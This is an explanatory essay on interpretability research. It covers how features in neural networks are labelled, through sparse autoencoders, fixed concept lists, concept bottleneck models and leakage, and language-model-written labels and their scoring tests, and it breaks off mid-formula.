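# The limits of human labels for the features of neural networks

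## Features, labels and the question

Neural networks learn from data, and nobody decides in advance what the numbers inside them will stand for. Interpretability researchers try to work this out after training. They often look for *features*, properties of the input or of the computation that a network represents, and give each one a *label*, a word or short phrase such as "Arabic text" or "plural nouns". People then reason with the labels. If a feature labelled "legal terms" was active, they conclude that the network treated the text as legal.

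Reasoning from labels is only as good as the fit between label and feature. The fit may be poor because the labeller had to choose from a short list, worked carelessly, or had no concept for the distinction the network makes. These causes have different remedies, and different evidence would reveal each one.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes on a new list. The list that one layer computes for one piece of input is called an *activation*. In a language model, each piece of input is a token, which is a word or part of a word. Even in Pythia-70M, a very small model that researchers use for experiments, each activation contains 512 numbers.

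A *neuron* is one position in the list, and it is active on an input when the number there is large. (Strictly, the word belongs to layers that apply a nonlinear function to each position separately, because only there does a single position have any special standing.)

Neurons are the natural first thing to label. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron responds to one visual feature, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. Some neurons in vision models come close to this, but others respond to a mixture of features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives the example of a neuron that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In large language models, neurons that respond to a single feature seem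 to be rare.

Elhage and colleagues explain the mixing by *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than there are numbers in its activations. They trained tiny networks to store five features, of unequal importance, in two numbers. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, and at 90% it kept all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. A network can store rare features this way because they seldom occur together and so seldom interfere. Activations with more numbers have room for far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the length of the activation.

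*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the geometry of a smaller case that is simple enough to do by hand, with three features in two dimensions. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three features: the text is in French, the text mentions a dog, and the text is a contract. Each feature gets an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two: (1, 0) for French, (−0.5, 0.87) for dogs and (−0.5, −0.87) for contracts. The activation is the sum of the arrows, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. To read a feature back, we take the dot product of the activation with that feature's arrow (multiply the first numbers together, multiply the second numbers together, and add the results) and replace any negative answer with zero.

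| Features present | Activation | Dot products (French, dog, contract) | Strengths read back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French, strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| French and dog, strength 1 each | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three, strength 1 each | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is present on its own is recovered exactly, whatever its strength. When two are present, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel, and no method can distinguish the resulting activation from that of a text with none of the features, because the two are identical. The scheme works well only because few texts have all three features, as a French contract about dogs would.

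The first neuron takes the value 1 for French and −0.5 for dogs or contracts. The second is positive for dogs and negative for contracts. Neither has a sensible label, although all three features do. The labels apply to *directions* (the arrows), so researchers look for directions instead.

Mixed neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two features with perpendicular arrows, turned by 45 degrees, also give two neurons that each respond to both features, without any crowding. The idea that features are directions is a hypothesis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) finds good support for the weak version, that some concepts correspond to directions, and cites work showing that the strong version, that all concepts do, is false for some models.

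### The sparse autoencoder

Nobody knows the arrows in a trained network, or how many there are, whereas in the toy case they were given. Researchers usually estimate them with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations by combining a few directions from a large dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used a simple version.

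The *encoder* takes an activation x and computes its dot product with every direction in the dictionary, adds a learned offset to each result and replaces negative numbers with zero. In symbols, c = ReLU(Mx + b), where the rows of the matrix M are the dictionary's directions, b holds the offsets, and ReLU is the function that turns negatives into zeros. The result c is the *sparse code*: one number for each dictionary entry, nearly all of them zero. The *decoder* multiplies each direction by its number in the code and adds them up, which gives a reconstruction x̂ = Mᵀc. Training adjusts M and b, over millions of activations, to reduce the loss

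L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the numbers in the code, weighted by α.

The toy case shows why the penalty is needed. Suppose the activation is (2, 0) and the dictionary already holds the three correct arrows. The code (2, 0, 0), which stands for French alone, rebuilds the activation perfectly. So does (3, 1, 1), which adds more French, a dog and a contract, because one unit of each arrow sums to zero. Both codes have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is 2α for the first and 5α for the second, so the first has the lower loss. The penalty also biases training towards strengths slightly below the true ones. With α at 0.2, the exact code has a loss of 0.40, while (1.9, 0, 0) has a loss of 0.39.

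Nothing in the loss refers to human readers, so it would be just as low if every direction were unreadable, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) observe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. After training, a person or, more often now, a language model labels a dictionary entry, called a *dictionary feature*, by looking at the passages on which it is most active and naming what they have in common. Researchers hope that each feature of the network has a close match in the dictionary, though a larger dictionary may replace one entry with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting.

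These notions are standard, but researchers have reservations about them. Sharkey and colleagues, a group of about thirty researchers from companies and universities, describe dictionary methods of this kind as the most popular way of breaking activations into parts without labelled data. Google's Gemma Scope 2, a suite built around sparse autoencoders, covers all of the company's Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). But Sharkey and colleagues also report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. They add that nobody has a satisfying formal definition of a feature. Sparse autoencoders have also done worse than simpler methods at detecting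 concepts that the researcher named beforehand, and a team at Google DeepMind gave them lower priority as a result. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept those results but argue that sparse autoencoders are still strong at finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. The limits of labels matter most for such concepts.

### Three jobs of a label

A dictionary feature might be active on plural nouns in algebra texts and nowhere else. It would be active on "roots" in "the roots of the equation", but not on "roots" in a gardening manual or "root" in an algebra book. A labeller who looks at the passages where it is strongest might see "roots", "matrices", "integers" and "polynomials", and write "plural nouns". Whether that is a good label depends on what it is used for.

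One job of a label is to describe when the feature is active. We can test this by giving someone the label and some fresh text, then counting how often they correctly guess where the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active only on plural nouns in algebra. The label "plural nouns" covers every case, but if an ordinary sample contains 1,000 plural nouns and only 20 of them are in algebra, 980 of the guesses will be wrong. On a sample drawn entirely from algebra textbooks, the same label is perfect. A description can therefore look better or worse depending on the text used to check it. Sharkey and colleagues recount an experiment on BERT, an earlier language model, in which annotators found dramatically different meanings in the same direction depending on which collection of text supplied the examples.

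A label may also have to single the feature out from similar ones. Suppose the dictionary also has features for plural nouns in chemistry, in contracts and everywhere, and a labeller writes "plural nouns" for all of them. Each label is true, but a reader can't tell which feature it names. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features from two small language models that human experts had labelled, and found "plural nouns" on 101 of them. In their notes, the experts described features in that group as active in "algebra contexts", in "scientific contexts" or in "multiple languages". So features roughly like the imagined one exist, and the label "plural nouns" hides the contexts that distinguish them.

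A label can describe a feature accurately without singling it out. Two features in different layers may be active on exactly the same words, so even an exact description of when they are active fits both. A label can also single out a feature without describing it, as a serial number does.

The label "plural nouns in algebra texts" also doesn't specify what the algebra feature does when it is active. The feature may raise the chance that the next word is "are", "of" or a mathematical symbol. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, trace this gap to the two halves of the autoencoder. The encoder's half of a feature determines when it is active, while the decoder's half determines what it adds to the activation, and later layers compute with what it adds. Labels drawn from activating text describe the encoder's half.

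Researchers test a prediction about a feature's effects by changing the feature and watching the output. Cunningham and colleagues found a dictionary feature that was active almost only on apostrophes. Removing it lowered the prediction of the letter "s" the most, as one would expect when the text so far is "let'". They also found two other features that were active on apostrophes, one in words like "we'll" and the other in words like "don't". The label "apostrophes" would fairly describe all three features, but it would be a poor way to tell them apart and a weak guide to what each one does.

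Liu and Deng ran such tests on a larger scale. They used the network's weights to predict which output token a feature promotes, and then set the feature to zero. In 88 to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer and model, this changed the token's score more than zeroing a control feature of matched size did. However, they had selected these features for having a coherent set of associated output tokens, and only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models met the thresholds they chose.

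The two kinds of test often agree, as *FADE* (2025) notes of earlier work, but they can disagree. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that labels written from activating text failed to capture what features did to the output. Labels that combined information about activating text and output effects performed best on both kinds of test.

### The question in three strengths

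The claim that human labels are too coarse for the features of networks can mean at least three things:

- **No fixed list suffices.** Whatever labels someone settles on before examining a network, it will have features that no entry fits.
- **No short phrase suffices.** Some features escape every phrase of a few words, even when the labeller is free to write anything.
- **No existing human concept suffices.** Some features escape descriptions of any length, because people lack the concepts from which to build one.

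The claim about concepts implies the claim about phrases, which implies the claim about lists, but the reverse implications don't hold. For example, a list that has "plural noun" and "algebra" only as separate entries has no label for the imagined feature, yet five ordinary words describe when the feature is active, and people learn the concepts behind those words at school.

A careless definition of "feature" can rule out in advance any feature that humans can't label. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties that humans understand. They decided against it because if AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, relied on an important chemical structure unknown to science, that structure should count as a feature too. Peng and colleagues, for their own purposes, tie concepts to descriptions in natural language and call a feature interpretable when it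 matches a single concept. Under that definition, a survey of interpretable features would never find one that can't be described in words. The question therefore has to cover whatever the network represents, whether or not humans can understand it.

Evidence for the claim about lists is easy to find, since it only takes features that a freely written phrase describes and no entry on the list does. A single list's failure is weak evidence because its owner can add the missing entry. The evidence would be stronger if the list kept falling short as it grew.

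A test of the claim about phrases should rule out bad labelling. The labellers should see the feature's near neighbours as well as the feature itself, and should have several attempts. If they find a better phrase, the earlier labelling was at fault, but if ten words still fail where a paragraph succeeds, the phrase is too short for the feature. By this standard, "plural nouns" is weak evidence for the claim, because the experts who wrote it knew more precise words and put some of them in the notes.

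Many failed descriptions are not enough to establish the claim about concepts, because the labellers may not have thought of the right concept. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to add numbers on a circular scale, like hours on a clock, using Fourier transforms. Researchers recognised the method only in retrospect, although mathematicians had known the concept for two centuries. Another possibility is that the direction is not a feature at all. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that people can find plausible labels even for arbitrarily chosen directions, so an entry that resists labelling could be a flaw in the dictionary and not a discovery. Good evidence would need a feature with regular effects on the network's behaviour, and people who cannot sort new cases even when given a description of any length. The evidence would be stronger if the same people learned to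 sort them after practising on examples, since they would then have acquired a concept they had lacked.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) cites a chess study that comes close to this. Four top grandmasters learned concepts that researchers had extracted from the chess program AlphaZero, and the paper describes those concepts as alien but learnable. But it also grants that any concept may be describable in ordinary language, even if the description is "long and cumbersome". If so, the paper's case for coining new words needs only the claim about phrases, and the claim about concepts might be false.

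## Labels chosen from a fixed list

The simplest way to label many features is to write a list of permitted labels, then have a program pick the best one for each feature. The results are repeatable, and anyone can check which labels were available. Fixed lists are therefore the easiest place to look for evidence on the claim that no list is sufficient.

### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced the method that most later work of this kind builds on. They applied it to image networks whose neurons, usually called units, repeat the same calculation at every position in the image, so each unit produces a coarse map of where it is active.

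To label activation maps, Network Dissection needed images in which someone had already marked where each concept appears. It merged several existing collections into Broden, which has 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and eleven colours. Every concept had to correspond to an English word, and position words such as "left" and "top" were dropped, which made the list coarser than the original annotations. For example, pixels originally marked "left front cat leg" became "cat", "leg" and, if the cat was black, "black".

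The method then works as follows:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activity at every position.
2. Set a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, enlarge the map to the size of the image, and mark the pixels above the threshold as active.
3. For each concept, count the pixels that are both active and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are either. This is the overlap score, or intersection over union (IoU). It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.
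4. Give the unit the concept with the highest score, provided the score is above 0.04.

Suppose the images contain a million pixels in total, so each unit is active on 5,000 of them. One unit responds only to sleeping dogs and another only to vertical rails. The list has "dog" and "fire escape", but no label for sleeping dogs or vertical rails.

| Unit responds to | Best entry | Pixels labelled | Pixels shared | Pixels in either | Score |
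| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sleeping dogs | dog | 20,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 0.25 |
| Vertical rails | fire escape | 3,000 | 250 | 7,750 | 0.03 |

The unit that responds only to sleeping dogs gets the label "dog", with a score six times the cut-off. A unit that responded to dogs in general, and whose 5,000 strongest pixels fell on dogs of every sort, would get the same label and the same score. The result therefore would not show that the first unit ignores dogs that are awake.

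The rail unit falls below the cut-off, so the method counts it as uninterpretable, although two ordinary words describe it perfectly. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept that people understand but Broden lacks. The share of units that get a label therefore depends on the list as well as on the network.

Bau and colleagues also measured how often the list fell short. Raters looked at 15 images for each unit, with the most active patches highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of the patches. The test included only units that people had already described well. In the last convolutional layer of one network, raters accepted 71% of the labels from Broden and 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, where units respond to simple colours and textures, they accepted 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attributed the poor result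 in the first layer to Broden's limited supply of colour and texture words. The result supports the claim about lists because people who could write any phrase described the same units well.

The labels were not arbitrary, though. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activations of one layer, so that each unit became a mixture of the original units. The rotated layer held the same information, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. If the labels had fitted every direction equally well, the rotation would not have caused such a drop.

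### Joining entries with AND, OR and NOT

A list of 1,197 words can express much more if the labeller combines them. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, labelled units with formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are far too many formulas to try, so their program scored the single words and kept the ten best. It then extended each of these with every other word, kept the ten best results, and repeated this step up to a maximum length.

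Mu and Andreas tested single-word labels and formulas combining several words on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise scenes. Single words, as used in Network Dissection, had an average overlap score of 0.059. Formulas of up to ten words averaged 0.099, which is 68% higher, and longer formulas brought only small gains. One unit had the single label "bullring", with a score of 0.05. The ten-word formula raised this to 0.17 by including bullrings, pitches, three kinds of court and three baseball terms, and excluding football fields and railings. Mu and Andreas concluded that the unit detects sports fields other than football fields.

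Their summary is easier to read than the formula, and a person wrote it after looking at the formula and the images. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) reports that researchers usually limit formulas to three words because long ones don't help readers. Anyone who wants a usable label therefore has to give up much of the extra overlap that longer formulas provide.

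A higher score also doesn't mean that the formula names the feature. Mu and Andreas found a unit whose formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", but they judged that it detects vertical rails, which Broden doesn't annotate. Suppose that cradles, buses and fire escapes each cover 3,000 pixels, with no overlap, and that each shares 250 pixels with the imaginary rail unit. The formula that joins them shares 750 pixels with the unit, out of 13,250 covered by either, which gives a score of 0.057. The unit now passes the cut-off, but a reader who sees only the formula would probably think of transport or furniture.

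Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 88 had learned some meaningful combination of concepts. For 28 of those 88, the words in the unit's formula were not obviously related, even though the images were.

Longer formulas also separate units that share a word. With single words, 15 units had the label "pool table" and 12 had "house", and only 42% of the labels in use belonged to one unit alone. With three-word formulas, 97% did. Units still share labels in newer work that uses single concepts. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports a layer of 2,048 neurons in which more than 146 have the label "dog". But unique formulas are weaker evidence of distinct features than they seem, because a search among millions of formulas will usually find a slightly different best match for each of two units even if the units differ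 only by noise.

An average of 0.099 is still low, and the cause might be the search instead of the list. La Rosa and Gilpin tested this with an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best formula of a given length. The older search had missed the best formula for 9% to 39% of units, depending on the network. But where the two searches disagreed, the better formula raised the average score only from 0.073 to 0.077 in one network, and by less in the other two. For three-word formulas, a perfect search would therefore score hardly any higher with the same list. The remaining gap must come from the list, the limit on length, the scoring rule or the units themselves.

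The scoring rule is part of the problem because it uses only a unit's strongest responses. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) pointed out in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that the formula may therefore be wrong about the weaker ones. They divided each unit's activity into several ranges and found a formula for each.

### Lists that anyone can extend

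Broden was expensive to build because people had to mark every concept in every image. Later methods instead use models that connect images with text. One such method, CLIP-Dissect, accepts any list of words and any set of unlabelled images (*From Colors to Classes*, 2025). The model CLIP measures how well each word fits each image, and the method gives a neuron the word whose fit across the images best matches the neuron's activity. Some neurons still have no clear label, so *From Colors to Classes* added a minimum score.

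La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, did the same for formulas. Their system uses a segmentation model, which marks the region of an image that fits a given word, even a word the model never saw in training. The user still writes a list but can add to it at any time without annotating images.

The advantage was clearest for a network that identifies bird species. The method produced irrelevant labels such as "pool table" and "car" when it used annotated images from an older collection of everyday scenes, and mostly "bird" and "animal" when it used a segmentation model limited to a standard list of objects. The average overlap for the strongest activations was 0.077 with a list that included species, colours and body parts, compared with 0.052 for the everyday scenes and 0.029 for the standard list.

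A hundred people then rated the labels from 1 to 5. Labels from the extended list scored higher for relevance to the task (4.30 against 2.59), but labels from the standard list scored higher for whether the concepts appeared in the active regions (3.83 against 3.32). La Rosa and Gilpin suspect that people find it hard to mark down "bird" when looking at a bird. Human ratings can therefore favour a label that is true but much too broad.

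They also showed how to repair a list. One unit in the scene network had a formula made up of "trade name", "brand name" and similar terms, but the images seemed to show shop windows. When they added the missing concepts and reran the search, the new formula included them and scored higher. The search drops a suggested word if it fits the unit worse than the existing ones, so users can't simply impose their own reading.

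The shop-window failure was therefore only weak evidence for the claim about lists. Other failures were harder to fix. La Rosa and Gilpin found units that responded to visual patterns missing from the list, and current segmentation models are poor at marking them. This is a limit of the tools, since English phrases such as "pattern of vertical bars" can describe these patterns.

Someone has to think of each word on a fixed list, whereas a language model can write free-text labels. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) uses a fixed list to narrow an otherwise unlimited choice. It also reports neurons in a model of infant learning that matched words absent from the model's training data, so a network can have a feature for something without being trained on the word for it.

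### Concepts defined by examples

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let users add a concept to the list by collecting pictures of it, sometimes as few as 30, instead of supplying a word. Their program feeds the network these pictures and a set of random ones, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The *concept activation vector* is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept's examples.

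The vector can be used to test whether the concept affects the network's answer. For a photograph of a zebra, the program calculates whether a small step in the "striped" direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". If it would for 90 out of 100 zebra photographs, the result is 0.9. Even a random collection of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the process with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and accepted a concept only if its results differed reliably from 0.5.

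Examples can express finer distinctions than a short list of words. For instance, the vectors for brown hair and black hair point in similar directions, but a classifier trained to separate the two finds the direction in which they differ. A user could also find the direction that separates two groups of pictures that nobody has named, provided someone can sort the pictures.

However, the vector depends on whatever separates the user's examples, which may differ from what the user meant by the label. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because chief executives wear suits and ties. The vector evidently included information about clothing that isn't part of the label "CEO".

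### Building the list into the network

The methods so far search for words that fit a network that has already been trained. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) instead trained networks to use a fixed list of concepts. The first part of each network predicts the listed concepts from an image, and the second part uses only those predictions to produce an answer. One network graded arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. Another identified 200 species of bird using 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

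If this works as intended, a user can read the network's reasons from the concept values and correct any values that are wrong. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact can change the bone spur value and get a new grade.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- **Independent:** the second part learns from the true concept values, which for birds are yes or no.
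- **Sequential:** the first part learns the concepts and is then frozen, and the second part learns from its predictions.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together, with one loss for the final answer and another for the concepts.

On the x-rays, all three versions did about as well as an ordinary network. On the birds, the independent and sequential versions got the species wrong about 24% of the time, compared with 19.9% for the joint version and 17.5% for an ordinary network. Accuracy on the birds therefore fell when the second part had to use the list unchanged, and joint training recovered most of the loss.

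Koh and colleagues explain the recovery by the ability of joint training to modify the concepts to suit the task. The sequential and joint versions allow such changes because they give the second part graded scores instead of yes or no. A reader would take scores of 0.97 and 0.91 both to mean "yes", but the second part can use the difference between them.

### Concept leakage

*Concept leakage* occurs when the value of a named concept carries information beyond what the name describes. Suppose a network has the single concept "black wings" and must tell crows from ravens. Both birds have black wings, so the concept should not help. But if the first part of the network gives crows 0.97 and ravens 0.91, the second part can classify every bird correctly by answering "crow" whenever the value is above 0.94. Every concept prediction is also correct, so testing concept accuracy would not detect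 the leakage.

If a birdwatcher tries to correct the network by raising a raven's value for black wings from 0.91 to 1, because the wings are certainly black, the network's answer changes to "crow".

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives a measure of leakage:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the correct answer, c is the yes-or-no value, ĉ is the graded value, and H is the uncertainty about y, in bits, that remains once we know the quantities after the bar. If crows and ravens are equally common, knowing that the wings are black leaves one bit of uncertainty. The graded value removes all of it, so the leakage is one bit.

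*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this by comparing graded and yes-or-no concept values on artificial data. In one data set the concepts had no bearing on the class, so a network that used only the concepts could do no better than chance. The network still reached high accuracy with graded values, but its accuracy fell to about 0.5, or chance, with yes-or-no values. Since the concepts were the same in both cases, the extra accuracy must have come from information in the graded values that the concept names don't describe.

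The same work also averaged many predictions, each made with random parts of the concept predictor switched off. When the averaged answers were based on graded values, accuracy was higher than with yes-or-no values on every data set, a sign that leakage continued. Basing them on yes-or-no values removed the leakage and still allowed for uncertainty about the concepts.

Researchers disagree about whether yes-or-no values fully prevent leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) argues that they do, by definition, provided the first part of the model learns the concepts without reference to the final task. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) argues that yes-or-no values can leak too. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) agrees, and says the leakage occurs through concepts that are irrelevant to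 the task.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as leakage. Suppose a network must answer whether a photograph of a bird contains a bicycle, and it answers no for most crows but wrongly answers yes for most ravens. The answer then helps to identify the species, although the label "bicycle" has nothing to do with birds. The formula above wouldn't count this as leakage, because it measures only what graded values add to yes-or-no ones, but someone reading the label would still be misled.

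*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that this remedy, separate training with yes-or-no concepts, lowers performance. Some researchers have therefore added a side channel, an extra path with no labels that carries whatever else the task needs. This keeps the unnamed information out of the named values, but nobody can read the side channel, and part of the model's answer now depends on it.

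*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that leakage is a consequence of the basic design, because standard training rewards a value for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for carrying other information. Some later designs replace each concept's single number with a list of numbers, which improves accuracy but tends to increase the leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* adds that values can leak information about one another. For example, the "black wings" value might reflect the shape of the beak. Such leakage makes the labels less reliable, though it may help the network correct its errors.

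Leakage is better evidence of a list's limits than a badly labeled unit. A bad label may come from a poor search or an awkward scoring rule. With leakage, the designers chose the list and trained the network to use it, but found that the network did better when it could also make distinctions that the list left out. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a proposal that leakage happens because the bottleneck has too few concepts for all the information in an image. Researchers who held this view added unnamed concepts to the bottleneck and let the network learn what they represented.

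The missing distinctions may still be easy to put into words. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* suggests treating leakage as a sign that the list needs revision, and describes ongoing work on ways for experts to propose new concepts after studying the graded values. In the crow and raven case, a birdwatcher could add "heavy bill" to the list, since ravens have heavier bills than crows.

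## Phrases written by a language model, and how they are tested

When a language model writes the labels, nobody has to think of a phrase such as "plural nouns in algebra texts" beforehand, and it is practical to label dictionaries with millions of entries. Wrong labels are easy to believe because they are fluent, and much of the research on automated labelling is about detecting them.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They showed GPT-4 passages on which a neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model, was active, and asked for a short description of the pattern. In a separate step, GPT-4 read the description and predicted how active the neuron would be on each word of a passage. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity. Most neurons are polysemantic, so a single short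 phrase often fit badly. Other researchers soon applied the method to sparse autoencoders. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) found that labels for autoencoder features scored significantly higher than labels for neurons.

### From activations to a phrase

Paulo and colleagues published an open version of the whole process. It has four steps:

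1. Run 10 million tokens of text through the network and record where each dictionary feature is active.
2. For each feature, pick 40 passages of 32 tokens on which it is active, mark the active tokens, and note how strong the activity was.
3. Give the passages to a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, with instructions to describe concisely what they have in common.
4. Give the resulting label to a second model, along with a mixture of passages, and test what it can predict.

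One feature was active in "will return to", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Its label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and also covered returns, reversals and shifts of state. "Going back" would have described those passages better, so this poor label isn't evidence that short phrases are insufficient.

Other labels are based on too few examples. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, 15% were never active in the 10 million tokens, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. This was partly because the text came in stretches of 256 tokens. With stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the autoencoder, only 5% were never active. The 32-token passages are also too short for a labeller to recognise a feature that depends on something said a page earlier. Paulo and colleagues expected their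 method to describe such features badly and left them for later work.

### Four tests of a label

In *simulation*, the test that Bills and colleagues used, a second model reads the label and predicts how strongly the feature is active on each token. Suppose the imagined feature that is active only on plural nouns in algebra is labelled "plural nouns". On the algebra passage "the roots of the polynomials are", its actual strengths might be 0, 8, 0, 0, 6, 0, and the second model might predict 0, 8, 0, 0, 8, 0. The correlation is 0.99. If the test also includes "the boots on the shelves are", from a shop's website, the feature is inactive throughout that passage, but the model again predicts 0, 8, 0, 0, 8, 0. The correlation across both passages falls to 0.62. According to Paulo and colleagues, researchers have traditionally run simulation only on passages where the feature is active, which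 in this example would give the higher correlation.

*Detection* is easier for the second model, which only has to say whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In *fuzzing*, the tester marks some tokens in each passage, either the ones on which the feature is active or others, and the model picks out the passages with correct marks. The two tests catch different mistakes. If a feature is active on only some plural nouns, the label "plural nouns" does well on fuzzing when the wrong marks fall on words like "of", but badly on detection, because most passages contain plural nouns. The label "algebra" does well on detection, but it is little help in deciding which word of an algebra passage should be marked.

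Both tests can catch a label that gives almost no information. For one feature in the first layer, the labelling model wrote that it responds to proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts, a description that covers almost any noun. This label scored 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing. For a feature a few layers later, a label about feminine pronouns and words for women scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing.

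*Intervention scoring* tests a label for what the feature does. The tester makes the feature more active while the network writes, then asks the second model how probable the label is, given the resulting text. The score is the average of

log p(label | altered text) − log p(label | ordinary text)

If the label has a probability of 1 in 1,000 after ordinary text and 1 in 10 after the altered text, the difference in log probability is log 100, or about 4.6. A strong enough intervention can make a network produce the same few words whatever the prompt, and that effect is trivial to label. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only interventions that shift the network's predictions by the same amount.

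They also asked people to rate labels for 81 features, using 700 passages. Fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Two cheaper tests, one based on how much the label helps a model predict the text and the other on the similarity between label and text, reached 0.34 and 0.32. They estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B would cost about $600 to $700 with either fuzzing or detection, compared with $18,700 for token-by-token simulation. However, the raters judged one passage at a time, so a broad label that was true of every passage could still get high marks, much as "bird" did in the image study by La Rosa and Gilpin.

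### Precision and recall

*Recall* is the share of passages activating the feature that a model accepts when it judges by the label, and it falls when the label is too narrow. *Precision* is the share of accepted passages on which the feature is active, and it falls when the label is too broad.

In a hypothetical collection of a million passages, the algebra feature is active on 100, and another 9,900 are about other kinds of mathematics. The feature's rate of one in 10,000 is already higher than Paulo and colleagues give as typical for a dictionary feature. One labeller writes "mathematics", and another writes "the word 'roots' in algebra", which fits 20 of the 100 active passages and none of the others in the collection.

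EleutherAI, the research group where most of that team works, describes a detection test that uses five active passages and twenty random inactive ones. A random passage has a 1% chance of being about mathematics, so in about four tests out of five, none of the twenty will be about mathematics. The first row of the table gives the result of such a test. The second row gives the result when the tester replaces the random passages with twenty about geometry and statistics.

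| Passages | "mathematics": precision | recall | "the word 'roots' in algebra": precision | recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 active, 20 random | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 5 active, 20 on other mathematics | 20% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| The whole million | 1% | 100% | 100% | 20% |

With random passages, "mathematics" gets a perfect score, although 99% of its predictions across the whole collection would be wrong. The test penalises the narrow label heavily and the broad one not at all. Larger samples don't solve this. Paulo and colleagues compared methods using 100 active passages and 100 random inactive ones, and with that mix we would expect "mathematics" to produce about one error in 200.

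In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) tried to correct what McCann calls recall bias. They observed that automated labels tend to be too broad, and they collected sentences that closely resemble the ones that activate a feature but don't activate it themselves. This amounts to replacing the first row of the table with the second. The bias affects how labels are written as well as how they are graded, because tuning a labelling model to do well on random passages rewards broad labels like "mathematics".

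A different formula can help, but only up to a point. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, scored each label on four active and four inactive passages with

I = 2r⁺r⁻ / (r⁺ + r⁻)

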